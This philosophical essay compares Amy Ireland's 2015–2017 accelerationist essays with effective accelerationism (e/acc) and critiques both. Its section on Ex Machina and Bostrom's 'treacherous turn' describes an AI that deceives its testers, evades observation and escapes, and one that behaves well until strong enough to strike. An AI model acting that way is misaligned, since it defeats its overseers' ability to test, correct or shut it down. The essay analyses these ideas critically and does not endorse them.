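# Amy Ireland's accelerationism and effective accelerationism (e/acc) compared

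## The common source: capital as a runaway process, from the 1970s to 2016

Accelerationism is a family of theories about the transformative forces of capitalism and technology. Some accelerationists want to intensify those forces, while others think nobody can hold them back. Amy Ireland, an Australian philosopher and experimental writer, came to it through Laboria Cuboniks (the feminist collective behind the *Xenofeminism* manifesto), the British publisher Urbanomic, and her research on xenopoetics, a poetics of the alien and the inhuman. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological growth, especially in AI. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis.

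Ireland's accelerationism and e/acc share a name because both start from the claim that markets and technology form a single self-reinforcing process, which writers in this tradition call techno-capital. The claim reached both through the English philosopher Nick Land, born in 1962. Ali Breland, in *Merchants of Death*, traces the origins of e/acc to Land's writings, though e/acc's proponents keep their distance from him. Land built on a French book from 1972 and on Karl Marx, whose ideas underlie that book.

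### What capitalism loosens and ties up again

The French book is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They picture a society as machinery for handling flows of people, goods, money and desire. Societies before capitalism "coded" these flows by tying them to fixed places and meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilles Deleuze*, a tribe credits everything it produces to the earth, and an empire credits everything to its despot. Deleuze and Guattari call the loosening of such codes, and of the roles and identities that go with them, deterritorialization.

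Deleuze and Guattari argue that capitalism loosens more than any earlier society did. Two flows, labour and money, have to meet before it can begin. Peasants lose the land to private owners, and the families and guilds that had supported them dissolve, leaving them only their capacity to work to sell. Merchants and usurers accumulate money that no longer depends on land or rank. Deleuze and Guattari insist that the meeting was an accident. Rome had private property, great fortunes, production for the market and a dispossessed proletariat, yet the result was a slave economy. Where the two flows meet, a bare rule of calculation replaces the old codes: connect labour with money and extract a surplus.

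Later retellings tend to omit the other half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory, in which capitalism also recaptures what it loosens. Capitalism, they write, is "continually reterritorializing with one hand what it was deterritorializing with the other", and they consider the two processes nearly impossible to tell apart. It frees the making of wealth from land and rank, then ties it to private ownership. It uproots populations, while nation, region and family return in new and often artificial forms. They count the fascist state as capitalism's most extravagant attempt at recapture. They attribute this recapture to capitalism itself, which pursues production without limit but only as the expansion of existing capital, so every barrier it overcomes returns on a larger scale.

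Later accelerationists often quote a passage in which Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. They ask whether a poor country should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, or whether one should go further with the market's own movement and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. The passage is mostly questions, with a "perhaps" in the middle, and is also about flows that might escape capitalism altogether, so it is hardly a plain recommendation of more capitalism.

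### £100, £110 and positive feedback

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), translates all this into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near one temperature, turning the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back to be amplified again, producing a howl within a second. Land matches deterritorialization with this runaway feedback and says accelerationism has never really talked about anything else. His main case is the circuit between commerce and industry, in which wider markets fund more machinery, which makes cheaper goods, which widen the markets further.

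The economic core of the idea is much older. Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), compares two ways of using money, writing C for a commodity and M for money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it (C–M–C). The business ends there, because the peasant wanted clothes and now has them. A merchant who buys 2,000 lbs of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 has followed a different path, M–C–M′, in which

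M′ = M + ΔM = £100 + £10.

The merchant starts and finishes with money. Since sums of money differ only in size, the increase is the whole point. But £110 is a limited sum too, and the reason for enlarging the £100 applies equally to it. If the merchant spends it on dinners, it stops being capital, and if he locks it in a chest, it earns nothing more. To keep it growing, he has to reinvest it. If every round yielded 10 per cent (Marx assumes no constant rate), the £110 would become £121, then £133.10. After *n* rounds, the original £100 would have grown to 100 × 1.1ⁿ pounds, passing £200 in the eighth round and £1,000 in the twenty-fifth.

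Each round's result is the next round's starting point, which makes the process a positive feedback loop. Marx calls the circulation of capital "an end in itself" and describes the capitalist as "capital personified", someone whose private aims have become those of the circuit. Deleuze and Guattari quote from this chapter and go further, arguing that the bourgeois takes his profit for purposes unrelated to his own enjoyment. The motive for growth does not guarantee growth, however, and Marx mentions a merchant who has to sell his cotton at a loss, for £50.

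### From a circuit to an intelligence

Land's thesis about capital has three steps. The first is that the circuit has a purpose of its own, because its aim is growth and people serve that aim whatever they privately want. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

In *Teleoplexy*, an essay in Urbanomic's *#Accelerate* reader (2014), Land joins technology to economics through the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production. A fisherman who spends a week making a net eats less that week but catches more fish afterwards, so he saves and makes a tool in the same act. Land concludes that technology and economics are barely distinct once accumulation is under way, and that each round of investment leaves more capable machinery.

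Land holds that as machinery takes over more of the calculating and designing, intelligence builds up in the capitalist process and ceases to belong to the people who serve it. Linartas Tuomas's *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), a study of Land's concept of capital, cites an interview in which Land calls capitalism and artificial intelligence the same process. Land had put it more luridly in his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", which describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". He later used the term "teleoplexy" for a process that seems to serve human ends while its own growth is the end. Diffractions Collective quotes his short definition of the term, "(self-reinforcing) cybernetic intensification".

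Land's step from purpose to intelligence is weak on its own. A forest fire also spreads through its own heat, and nobody thinks a fire is intelligent. Land needs the further premise that what accumulates is machinery able to calculate, and that this machinery will escape its owners' control. Tuomas grants that automation gives this premise some support, but doubts that capital is becoming independent of human beings in the way Land celebrates. Against Land's vision of a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours, Tuomas raises the climate crisis.

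Tuomas finds Land's reading of Deleuze and Guattari selective because Land concentrates on deterritorialization and dismisses their later warnings that it can do harm. For Deleuze and Guattari, recapture is part of how capitalism works, so removing its restraints would only bring new ones. Land, by contrast, treats whatever slows capital as interference with it, as "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". David Cunningham, in the review *A Marxist heresy?*, notes that the chief interference in Land's later writing is the state. If the restraints are external to capital, removing them seems to let it develop according to its own nature.

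### Warwick, and the feminist line

Land worked out most of this at the University of Warwick, where he taught philosophy. He first looked to an insurrection against capitalism to break the human habit of seeing ourselves at the centre of reality, but later decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better. Vincent Lê dates this change to between 1988 and 1993 in *The no-human future* (Aeon, 2026). In 1994 Land wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line Matthew d'Ancona uses to open his portrait of him, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

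The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, formed at Warwick in 1995 around Land and the cyberfeminist theorist Sadie Plant. Lê names both as founders, while Clarice Pelotas Rios, in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* (2025), names Plant and says Land took over after she left the university. The writers Mark Fisher and Kodwo Eshun and the musician Kode9 passed through the group. It mixed philosophy with rave culture, science fiction and the occult, and practised what it called hyperstition, making fictions that help bring about what they describe.

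The Australian collective VNS Matrix had already published a cyberfeminist manifesto in 1991, calling itself "the virus of the new world disorder". Cyberfeminists of the time liked to side with the zero in binary code, which a culture built around the One had read as mere absence. Plant's own argument, set out at length in her book *Zeros + Ones* (1997), is roughly that men have treated both women and machines as tools that carry out orders, pass on messages and reproduce what someone else has designed. But a tool that becomes complex enough, she argues, starts to do things its user never planned. Women and machines therefore slip out of control together, and control is lost by "Man", the master who believed he was the author of the whole arrangement.

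Plant and Land apply the same thought to feedback in their joint essay "Cyberpositive". They complain that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, treated positive feedback as an enemy and so made the field a science of stability, fortified against the future. They coined "cyberpositive" for the runaway processes that Wiener had feared. They called the defence against these processes the Human Security System, a sort of thermostat for humanity and, on Pelotas Rios's reading, for patriarchy. They also contrasted catastrophe with "anastrophe", the idea that what looks like collapse from the past is the future coming together.

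Pelotas Rios also shows that Land's feminism predated his interest in computers. In a 1988 essay, he held that only a feminist politics could be resolutely revolutionary, and he drew on Luce Irigaray and Monique Wittig to imagine a feminist guerrilla war against modernity. Pelotas Rios's essay is advocacy, and Land has since spoken of much of his early work as belonging to "another life", but the passages she quotes make it hard to treat feminist accelerationism as a late addition to a theory about markets. Ireland traces a similar lineage in an essay on Urbanomic's site, following accelerationism from "Cyberpositive" through Land's 1990s articles to "Teleoplexy".

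### A critic's word and what others did with it

None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. The word is usually credited to the critic Benjamin Noys, who used it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for a strand of French theorists who wanted to radicalize capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms*, a blogger's history of the movement, dates the name to 2008, among bloggers responding to the financial crash.

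The sources disagree about whether capitalism can be pushed to collapse, though Noys's phrase has left a popular impression that all accelerationists want to make things worse until it does. Some lean towards that view. Marx told an audience in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution", and the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard wrote in 1972 that capitalism would perish through excess. Deleuze and Guattari reject the idea, writing that "no one has ever died from contradictions". They argue that crises sustain capitalism, which works better the more it breaks down. Land sees no difference between capitalism's destruction and its intensification, so he isn't waiting for a collapse. The militant accelerationism described in GNET's *Behind the Skull Mask* (2024) does aim for collapse, but it is a far-right terrorist current, in part white-supremacist, and shares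 little with these theories beyond the name.

The political split came in 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They wanted to keep the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built and use them for common ends, writing that the existing platform "does not need to be destroyed. It needs to be repurposed". Left accelerationism thus depends on separating technology from capital. Land calls this separation artificial because, he argues, anything that reliably feeds acceleration must by its nature be capital. That makes his claim true by definition, since even a planned economy would count as capital if it grew fast enough. Cunningham makes the stronger objection that repurposing something means steering it, which is different from speeding it up.

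The position called right accelerationism is largely Land's own, and Xenogothic argues that he developed it in response to the left version. By then he had also become a leading figure of neo-reaction, an anti-democratic movement on the online right, which he named "the Dark Enlightenment" in a long 2012 essay.

From about 2016, a group of bloggers rejected both camps. Unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc, holds that no politics of the left or the right can steer the process. Vincent Garton, its best-known writer, accused the right of also trying to slow the process, since it kept designing forms of government to contain the explosion it claimed to welcome. His answer to the question of what is to be done was "Let go". Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* argues that Garton's "anti-praxis" refused to make human agency the measure of the world, but left people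 free to act and experiment outside the institutions that normally define political action. It disputes the common reading of "Let go" as advice to do nothing.

Feminists split over much the same question. Laboria Cuboniks's *Xenofeminism* manifesto treated technology as an unfulfilled means of emancipation and the future as something to plan and build by reason, which Pelotas Rios contrasts with the Ccru's surrender to a process already under way. The blogger n1x sided with the Ccru in "Gender Acceleration" (2018), which retells the history of computing as a series of escapes from masculine control. Her first case is Multics, an early operating system with military backing. After Bell Labs gave up on it, engineers there made a smaller replacement and called it Unix, which sounds like "eunuchs". In n1x's reading, the castrated system is the one that spread. She also compares the Turing test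 to the experience of trans women. A machine passes by convincing a human judge that it is human, and for trans women too, she writes, "passing equals survivability".

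## Ireland's essays of 2015 to 2017: capital, agency and the end of "Man"

Ireland has written on both sides of that feminist split. She co-wrote the *Xenofeminism* manifesto with five others, and Goh (2019) recalls in *Appropriating the Alien* that members of Laboria Cuboniks took turns reading it aloud at its Berlin launch in May 2015. In spring 2017 she published two essays, "Black Circuit" and "The Poememenon", in which nobody can plan the future as the manifesto proposes, and Plant's "Man" is coming to an end.

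### Yeats's cones and Land's circuits

Ireland (2017) begins "The Poememenon: Form as Occult Technology" with the poet W. B. Yeats. In *A Vision* (1925, revised 1937), which grew out of his wife George's automatic writing, Yeats drew history as two cones, one nested upside down inside the other. A spiral, or gyre, turns in each. As one widens, the other narrows, and at the limit history makes what Yeats called a catastrophic jump from one cone to the other. A full cycle lasts about two thousand years. Ireland keeps this shape but sets aside his dates, which put the last turn of the present cycle in 2050. She argues that modernity appears as a straight line but still relies on circles such as the calendar and the business cycle. In her account, real novelty has the shape of a spiral, which circles round without returning to the same place.

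Land supplies the mechanism by reading the spiral as positive feedback driven by Marx's M–C–M′ circuit. He criticizes Wiener's cybernetics for lumping together two kinds of runaway circuit. A short-range circuit only makes more of the same until something stops it, as a howling loudspeaker gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit. A long-range circuit keeps going because it redesigns itself. Ireland holds that feedback in a long-range circuit eventually becomes so dense that the result differs in kind from what came before and cannot be measured quantitatively.

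Ireland (2017) gives an illustration in *Black Circuit*, recalling how Plant's *Zeros + Ones* opens with the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen. As they multiplied, they gave off the gas as waste. By Ireland's account, this caused the greatest extinction the earth has seen and produced the atmosphere that human beings would later need.

Neither Ireland nor Land offers a way to tell a long-range circuit from a short-range one before it has run its course. A speculative bubble also feeds on itself and looks like a new era to those inside it. Ireland assumes that capitalism is the long-range kind, and most of her argument depends on this.

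### "What does capitalism want with you?"

Ireland treats runaway economic growth as primary and all attempts to regulate it as secondary. She therefore asks "What does capitalism want with you?" She finds it naive to ask whether people want capitalism, since that question comes from the common belief that people started growth for their own purposes and can regulate it.

Ireland follows Land in calling this kind of wanting "teleonomy", a biologists' word for things that look purposeful though nobody planned them, so "want" does not imply a conscious wish. Suppose a firm buys a loom to make cloth. Its rivals have looms too, so it has to spend its profits on a better loom, and then on a better one still. After enough rounds, the firm is making cloth to pay for looms, though everyone involved still believes the looms are there to make cloth. Ireland uses "teleoplexy" for both this reversal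 of means and ends and its disguise.

Ireland answers that capitalism needs people as reproductive organs for machines, carrying each invention forward to the next. She quotes Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines "serve that they may rule" and reward anyone who replaces them with better ones. Eventually the machines can do this without people, and intelligence becomes free. Ireland says its emancipation coincides with "the termination of the possibility of emancipation for the human".

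That last step needs more support than she gives it. A process that no longer depends on people might destroy them, but it might also leave them alone. Even the microbes that oxygen poisoned were not wiped out, and their descendants still live in mud and in the human gut.

The oxygen story does show what Ireland means by anastrophe. The same events were a catastrophe for the older microbes and the beginning of a world that animals could live in. She turns Plant and Land's contrast into a claim about knowledge, that someone who understands the spiral can read a catastrophe backwards as the assembly of something new. Novelty and fate then become one process seen from two ends. But we can read the oxygen story backwards only because it is over, and nobody can read the present that way while living through it.

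### Does order run backwards in time?

Ireland supports the backward reading with an argument from physics, most of which she quotes from Land. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, increases over time, and this increase distinguishes the future from the past. Living things and machines build up order, so entropy falls where they are. Land only asks whether they therefore run backwards in time, but Ireland states that such a fall registers as a "time anomaly". On this argument, capitalism can look like an invasion from the future as it assembles itself.

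A kitchen freezer shows where this goes wrong. A kilogram of water at 0 °C gives up about 334,000 joules as it freezes. If the motor uses another 150,000 joules to pump that heat out, 484,000 joules end up in a kitchen at 20 °C. Dividing each quantity of heat by the absolute temperature gives the change in entropy:

- water: −334,000 ÷ 273 ≈ −1,220 joules per kelvin
- kitchen: +484,000 ÷ 293 ≈ +1,650 joules per kelvin

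The water has become more orderly, but total entropy has risen by about 430 joules per kelvin, and a clock inside the freezer still runs forwards. The second law of thermodynamics allows local falls in entropy as long as the total does not fall. Factories and data centres also create order locally while raising total entropy through the waste heat they release. Ireland comes close to granting this in an autumn 2016 interview, which Schmaltz (2021) republished in *From the Archive*. There she describes networks as "pockets of alter-time" inside a universe still heading for heat death.

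The argument has some value as a metaphor for how expectations organize growth, but it gives no reason to think that one particular future is already settled. Investors build a railway for passengers who do not exist yet, the railway attracts towns, and the towns supply the passengers. The investors acted on a forecast they already had, even if the story told from the end sounds as if the towns had summoned the line. Many railways built on such forecasts went bankrupt. Effective accelerationists later turned to thermodynamics to make their own case.

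### Hyperstition, and a scholar who does not exist

Ireland defines hyperstition as "the production of cause from effect". Her main example is accelerationism. Land invents the word "teleoplexy", the word spreads, and people who believe in the process start to write and build as though it were real, which makes it more real. In much the same way, a rumour that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. Each cause in a bank run comes before its effect. Ireland claims a good deal more for hyperstition, calling it "the real truth of philosophy".

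Her other example, which opens "Black Circuit", is Jack Parsons, a rocket scientist and occultist who performed rituals in the Mojave Desert in 1946 to bring the demon Babalon to earth. In 1949 he wrote that she would appear within seven years. Ireland points out that the Dartmouth conference, which launched artificial intelligence as a field, took place in 1956, and says there is no earlier written record of the term "artificial intelligence". But the organizers had used it in their proposal of August 1955. More importantly, there isn't even a rumour to link the prophecy to the organizers, and Ireland doesn't show how it could have influenced them.

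"The Poememenon" also practises what it describes, by mixing invented sources with real ones. Yeats made up the Arabian sect and the book of 1594 from which his cones supposedly came, and Ireland reports both as fact. She adds the fictional Dr Fiona "Fi" Xia, who deciphers an ancient codex that begins with the opening lines of Land's essay "Meltdown". The notes, which a Portuguese edition, Ireland's *The Poememenon* (2025), keeps, give page numbers and a dead web link for Xia's papers. They cite Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Brian Reed's study of recent poetry the same way, and those are real. The joke suits the theory, but it means that the essay's history of its own ideas can't be used as evidence.

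It is also hard to tell how much of the doctrine is hers. Synthetic Zero's *The Poememenon* (2017), a notice from the week the essay appeared, describes her as working Land's accelerationism through Yeats. In one of her own notes, she says she is dealing mainly with Landian ideas, lately grouped as unconditional accelerationism. She takes the two kinds of circuit, the reversal of means and ends, and the entropy passage from Land, and anastrophe from Plant and Land together. She contributes the link to Yeats, the reversed question and a theory of poetry. But she seldom writes "Land thinks", and she openly sides with him when she calls the reversed question the shrewder one.

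### Books without authors or readers

The essay takes its title from its theory of poetry. "Poememenon" seems to cross "poem" with "noumenon", Kant's word for a thing as it is apart from our experience of it, and Ireland uses it for what the runaway process does to writing. Deleuze and Guattari had asked which path was the revolutionary one. Ireland asks whether it means defending the human subject and restraining the process, or siding with the process at the subject's expense. She adds that the prospect of doom hardly makes this sound like a choice. In her view, avant-garde writers have spent centuries overthrowing authorities but now hesitate to overthrow the last one, the human author.

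One of Ireland's examples is Darby Larson's *Irritant*, a single computer-generated paragraph of more than 600 pages. It starts from a set of 70 words and replaces one of them every 4,000 words until none of the originals is left, after about 280,000 words. Such a book nearly eliminates the reader as well as the writer. Larson still chose the rule, but Ireland regards the programmer's part as one step in an automation that keeps growing. Since 2017 language models have reduced the writer's part much as she expected, though they mostly produce fluent, readable prose at people's request.

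### Woman as zero

"Black Circuit" tells a similar story, with women and machines in place of capital. Ireland starts from Luce Irigaray, who argued that Freud describes a girl as a little man with something missing. In this account, woman counts as zero. She serves as a mirror in which man sees himself whole, men exchange her like money and goods, and in childbearing she is "the machine in the service of a master-proprietor", who puts his own mark on the product.

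Plant accepts the zero but treats it as a strength. In binary notation, a zero on its own stands for nothing, but adding one after a 1 makes two (10), and adding another makes four (100). Someone with no fixed identity can likewise imitate any identity, and goes unwatched because they seem only to reflect others. Software is similarly hidden behind a friendly interface. Ireland calls the resulting alliance a "black circuit", in which women and machines deal directly with each other, unseen by the man who believes both belong to him.

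She also distinguishes reproduction from replication. Reproduction goes through someone else to bring back the same thing, as when a man needs a woman in order to have a son who carries his name. Replication doesn't require anyone else, and the copy can differ from the original. Her clearest case is Gabe Ibáñez's film *Automata* (2014), in which a "second protocol" forbids robots to modify themselves. A woman who illegally alters robots frees Cleo, a sex robot, from this rule. Cleo builds a successor that no human could have designed and sets out across a radioactive desert. The film's hero has a pregnant wife who wants to raise their child inside the walls of one of the last cities. Ireland associates the dwindling human family with the economy of reproduction, and the robots that go on improving each other with that of replication.

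### Ava, Caleb and Nathan

Ireland's best example of a tool that turns out to be the user comes from Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015). Nathan, the head of a company much like Google, has built a series of machines that look like women, and he uses the older ones for housework and sex. He brings a young employee, Caleb, to his compound to talk to the newest, Ava, and judge whether it can think. Caleb thinks he is the examiner, but Nathan thinks he is using Caleb to find out whether Ava can charm its way out. Ava reads Caleb's tiny facial movements to work out what he desires, and causes power cuts so that they can talk unobserved. It also gains an ally in Kyoko, the silent earlier model who waits on Nathan.

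The men discover this at different times, and always too late. Caleb is the first to doubt himself, and cuts open his own arm to check for metal. Nathan thinks he is in control until Kyoko stabs him with a sushi knife. Even then, Caleb waits in the corridor for Ava, but Ava shuts him in a room like its old cell and leaves. Ireland thinks most critics repeated Caleb's mistake when they mistook the machine's human face for the machine itself. She returned to seduction as a way in for technology in her later work on cuteness.

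She compares the plot to the "treacherous turn" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014). While an AI is weak, it has reason to behave well, since it would otherwise be shut down. Once it is strong enough, the same goals give it reason to strike. Testers can therefore learn very little from its good behaviour. Ireland also quotes a stranger variant, in which an AI lets its makers switch it off because it expects its successor to have the same goal.

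This variant fits badly with Ireland's other essay, "The Poememenon", because it requires a goal that survives from one version of a machine to the next. In a note to that essay, she argues that a process which keeps redesigning itself undermines the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's view that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. She can still borrow the disguise from Bostrom, but she has given up the fixed goal that the disguise serves.

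Parts of the film also don't fit Ireland's reading. Nathan set up the escape as a test, and Ava cannot get out without Caleb, so the circuit still passes through two men. Unlike Cleo, Ava does not build a successor. Ireland says she turns to fiction because we could recognize a perfect deceiver only when it was too late. She may be right, but this also means the theory can't be tested beforehand, since an obedient machine and a treacherous one would look alike until the end.

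### The manifesto against the essays

The 2015 manifesto *Xenofeminism* concerns the same technology and sets out how to use it. In Glass Bead's text, the movement "seeks to strategically deploy existing technologies to re-engineer the world". The manifesto proposes open-source medicine and shared laboratories in the home, and raises the question of whether people can "hack" gender through hormones as they hack software. It argues that technology is not inherently progressive and should stop serving capital alone. It also treats hyperstition as a tool for spreading "the desires we want to desire", whereas "The Poememenon" presents people as the instruments of hyperstition.

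The conflict is sharpest over the distinction between what is and what ought to be. Glass Bead calls the work of separating them "an infinite task", warns against abandoning it, and ends its text with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" In her 2017 note, Ireland says that the runaway process collapses the distinction, and with it the basis of human political agency.

The manifesto's other authors, whom aly (2020), in *Xenofeminism*, lists as Helen Hester, Lucca Fraser, Diann Bauer, Katrina Burch and Patricia Reed, may not fully explain this. aly finds contradictions in the text itself, which treats nature both as a prison to escape and as all there is. But Ireland defended the manifesto in her own voice in the Schmaltz interview, only months before the essays came out. She said there that reason is a neutral tool for "the universal betterment of our material conditions". When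 Schmaltz asked what connected this feminism to her poetics, she answered, "A rift." The two invert each other's idea of agency, and she called her loyalty to both "a positive contradiction".

The two projects might be reconciled by timescale, if people can use technology to free themselves for some decades before the machines leave them behind, but the manifesto leaves little room for that because it calls itself "a wager on the long game of history". A better route starts from Ireland's own claim that nobody can know in advance where a self-redesigning process will go. If so, nobody can say that steering is bound to fail or that human emancipation is bound to end, which makes the wager reasonable but leaves the conclusion of "The Poememenon" unsupported. Ireland can pursue both projects as a writer and a feminist, but, as she more or less admits, they give contradictory accounts of who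 can act on the process.

### Is this fatalism?

Critics had already accused Plant of leaving women nothing to do. In 1997 Caroline Bassett asked whether cyberfeminism was a politics or only a technology, meaning a change in women's favour that they "can do very little about". Lê (2022), who quotes Bassett in *The Most Radical Philosopher*, accepts much of this criticism and calls Plant's position "a feminism without women", because it frees qualities associated with women and leaves actual women aside. Ireland describes the same position approvingly as "a feminism of forces, not individuals", so the criticism applies to her too. In 2019 Sophie Lewis, whom aly quotes, dismissed Ireland's statements as "esoteric, ecstatic and/or nihilist-apolitical".

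The best reply her texts allow is that fatalism separates people from fate, whereas in her account the process happens through what people do, such as writing the code and spreading the ideas. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered a similar objection by saying that a patient fated to recover may be fated to do so by calling a doctor, so he still has reason to call one. Ireland's own practice at the time was hardly passive. She told Schmaltz about her 3D-printed poems, roughly the size of tennis balls, which pass for ornaments in the homes of people who don't know they contain a text. She was also working with the artist Linda Dement on a text that multiplies like cancer cells, meant to bring unpredictability back into art as social control by measurement was closing in on it.

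So the charge of passivity fails, but the reply doesn't help someone who wants a different outcome. Chrysippus's patient wants to get well, whereas Ireland invites people to take part in a process that ends their own hopes of emancipation. She argues that they cannot prevent it because capitalism is a long-range circuit and the future has in some sense already happened, but she has not established either claim.

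## Effective accelerationism from 2022: growth as a duty and a promise

Effective accelerationism began five years after Ireland's essays, among engineers rather than philosophers. Its founders share her view that capital is more than a human tool. They add that people have a duty to speed it up and can expect to benefit if they do.

### From anonymous tweets to a venture capitalist's creed

Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and on secret projects at Google X. In July 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the podcast Manifold, that he had felt watched at work and opened an anonymous account so that he could think in public. He picked a name that would make people connect him with Amazon. During the pandemic he talked at length in Twitter's live audio rooms with others who felt frustrated in big technology firms. The New Atlantis reports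 that he has admitted the May 2022 announcement was partly a "shitpost". The name "effective accelerationism" mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously.

In July 2022 Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon says he wrote it during his last two weeks of holiday before founding a chip company, Extropic. The movement's audience grew after ChatGPT appeared late that year and after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause their most powerful AI work for at least six months. On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which closes with a list of "patron saints" that starts with Beff Jezos and bayeslord and includes Nick Land. Forbes identified Verdon as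 Beff Jezos that December, against his will. Later that month he defended billionaires' power over the future as a kind of "proof-of-stake voting", according to Fortune (2023). In cryptocurrency, proof-of-stake systems give more say to those who hold more coins.

Andreessen still promotes these ideas. In August 2025 he discussed e/acc's "thermodynamic roots" on the podcast Hermitix (Andreessen and Ellis, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, 2025), and on New Year's Day 2026 his firm reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto. That March, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on the a16z crypto show (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). Buterin prefers "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration), which means building AI carefully enough to avoid losing control of it. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) had by then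 declared e/acc mostly dead because AI had become normal. Verdon thinks his side won the argument over regulation, "at least for now".

### The argument of the *Notes*

Verdon and bayeslord wrote in loose points, which fit into seven steps:

1. Matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, a process called dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.
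3. Life is matter of this kind. It replicates because more copies capture more energy.
4. Intelligence speeds this up by finding patterns that lead to resources, and becomes conscious once it is large enough.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. No central authority can understand so chaotic a system well enough to control it, and attempts at control suppress the variety it needs to adapt.
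7. People should therefore help the process accelerate towards a "technocapital singularity".

Dissipative adaptation is the physicist Jeremy England's idea. A pan of water gives a rough picture of how a flow of energy can create order. Over a very low flame the water stays still, but over a higher one it forms rolling currents, which carry the heat upwards faster. The mathematics comes from Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, and compares a change with the same change run backwards:

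P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that produces 10k of entropy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than its exact reversal.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more energy, but the equation doesn't compare one future with another. A dry log would produce a lot of entropy by burning, yet it can lie in a shed for twenty years because nobody lights it. England's formula for comparing two outcomes also includes how easily each can be reached, which may matter more than the entropy. Physics therefore allows civilizations to grow but doesn't make their growth likely.

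The case against central control draws on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, for an average of two. The offspring of the second half make up three quarters of the next generation, so if offspring leave as many as their parents did, the average rises to 2.5. If everyone leaves two, the average stays at two.

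Hsu suggested to Verdon that we could keep as much variety as possible while reducing the risk of things going very badly for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes as the worst outcomes. But markets routinely make it through limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose and so leads people to invest in riskier companies. Fisher's population also improves because the less fit leave fewer descendants, and that process can't work if a failed experiment kills everyone.

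### From heat to duty

Even if the physics were right, the duty to accelerate would not follow. The philosopher David Hume warned in the eighteenth century against going from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon and bayeslord take that step when they propose following the "will of the universe". A reader commenting below the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients feed younger living things, reasoning that few people would accept from their own doctor.

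The appeal to nature doesn't single out acceleration. Regulators and effective altruists also capture energy and produce entropy, so thermodynamics explains them just as well as it explains Extropic. A comment on *The slow death of the accelerationist* makes this point and adds that e/acc's proponents should explain where anything unnatural could come from.

Verdon offered two better arguments in 2026. The first, which he sums up as "accelerate or die", is that anyone who wants their genes, ideas or company to last has to adapt as fast as their rivals. This is reasonable advice for someone who already wants to last, and it doesn't assume that the universe has a will. But Verdon also says that whatever changes quickly stops resembling what it was. This implies that standing still is risky for people who want humanity to survive, but that changing too fast may also destroy it.

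His other argument is that effective altruists measure the wrong thing. He regards pleasure and pain as "biased and noisy" signals of whether a creature will survive, and prefers to measure the energy a civilization captures. For this he uses the Kardashev scale, which in the astronomer Carl Sagan's version is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10,

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73. Ten times as much would give 0.83, whether the extra power ran hospitals or a war. Verdon is right that the number is objective, but he still needs a reason to want it higher.

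### Would conscious machines win?

Some people worry that superintelligent machines might have no experiences, and that a universe full of them would be worthless however much they achieved. Verdon and bayeslord see no need to worry about such "zombies", because they think conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over them.

Competition, however, depends only on what a system does and what it costs to run. If two machines design the same reactor using the same electricity, customers have no reason to prefer the conscious one. Consciousness would give a machine an advantage only if it improved the work or made it cheaper. Verdon and bayeslord posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain size. If that were true, there would be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. Consciousness may have helped animals to think, but engineers may reach the same abilities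 another way, just as airliners fly faster than birds without flapping their wings.

Verdon's later remarks also make it hard to see why he should object to a universe of highly intelligent beings without consciousness. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and called more intelligence for civilization "the ultimate good", a standard that such a universe would meet.

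### Land's machine, now working for us

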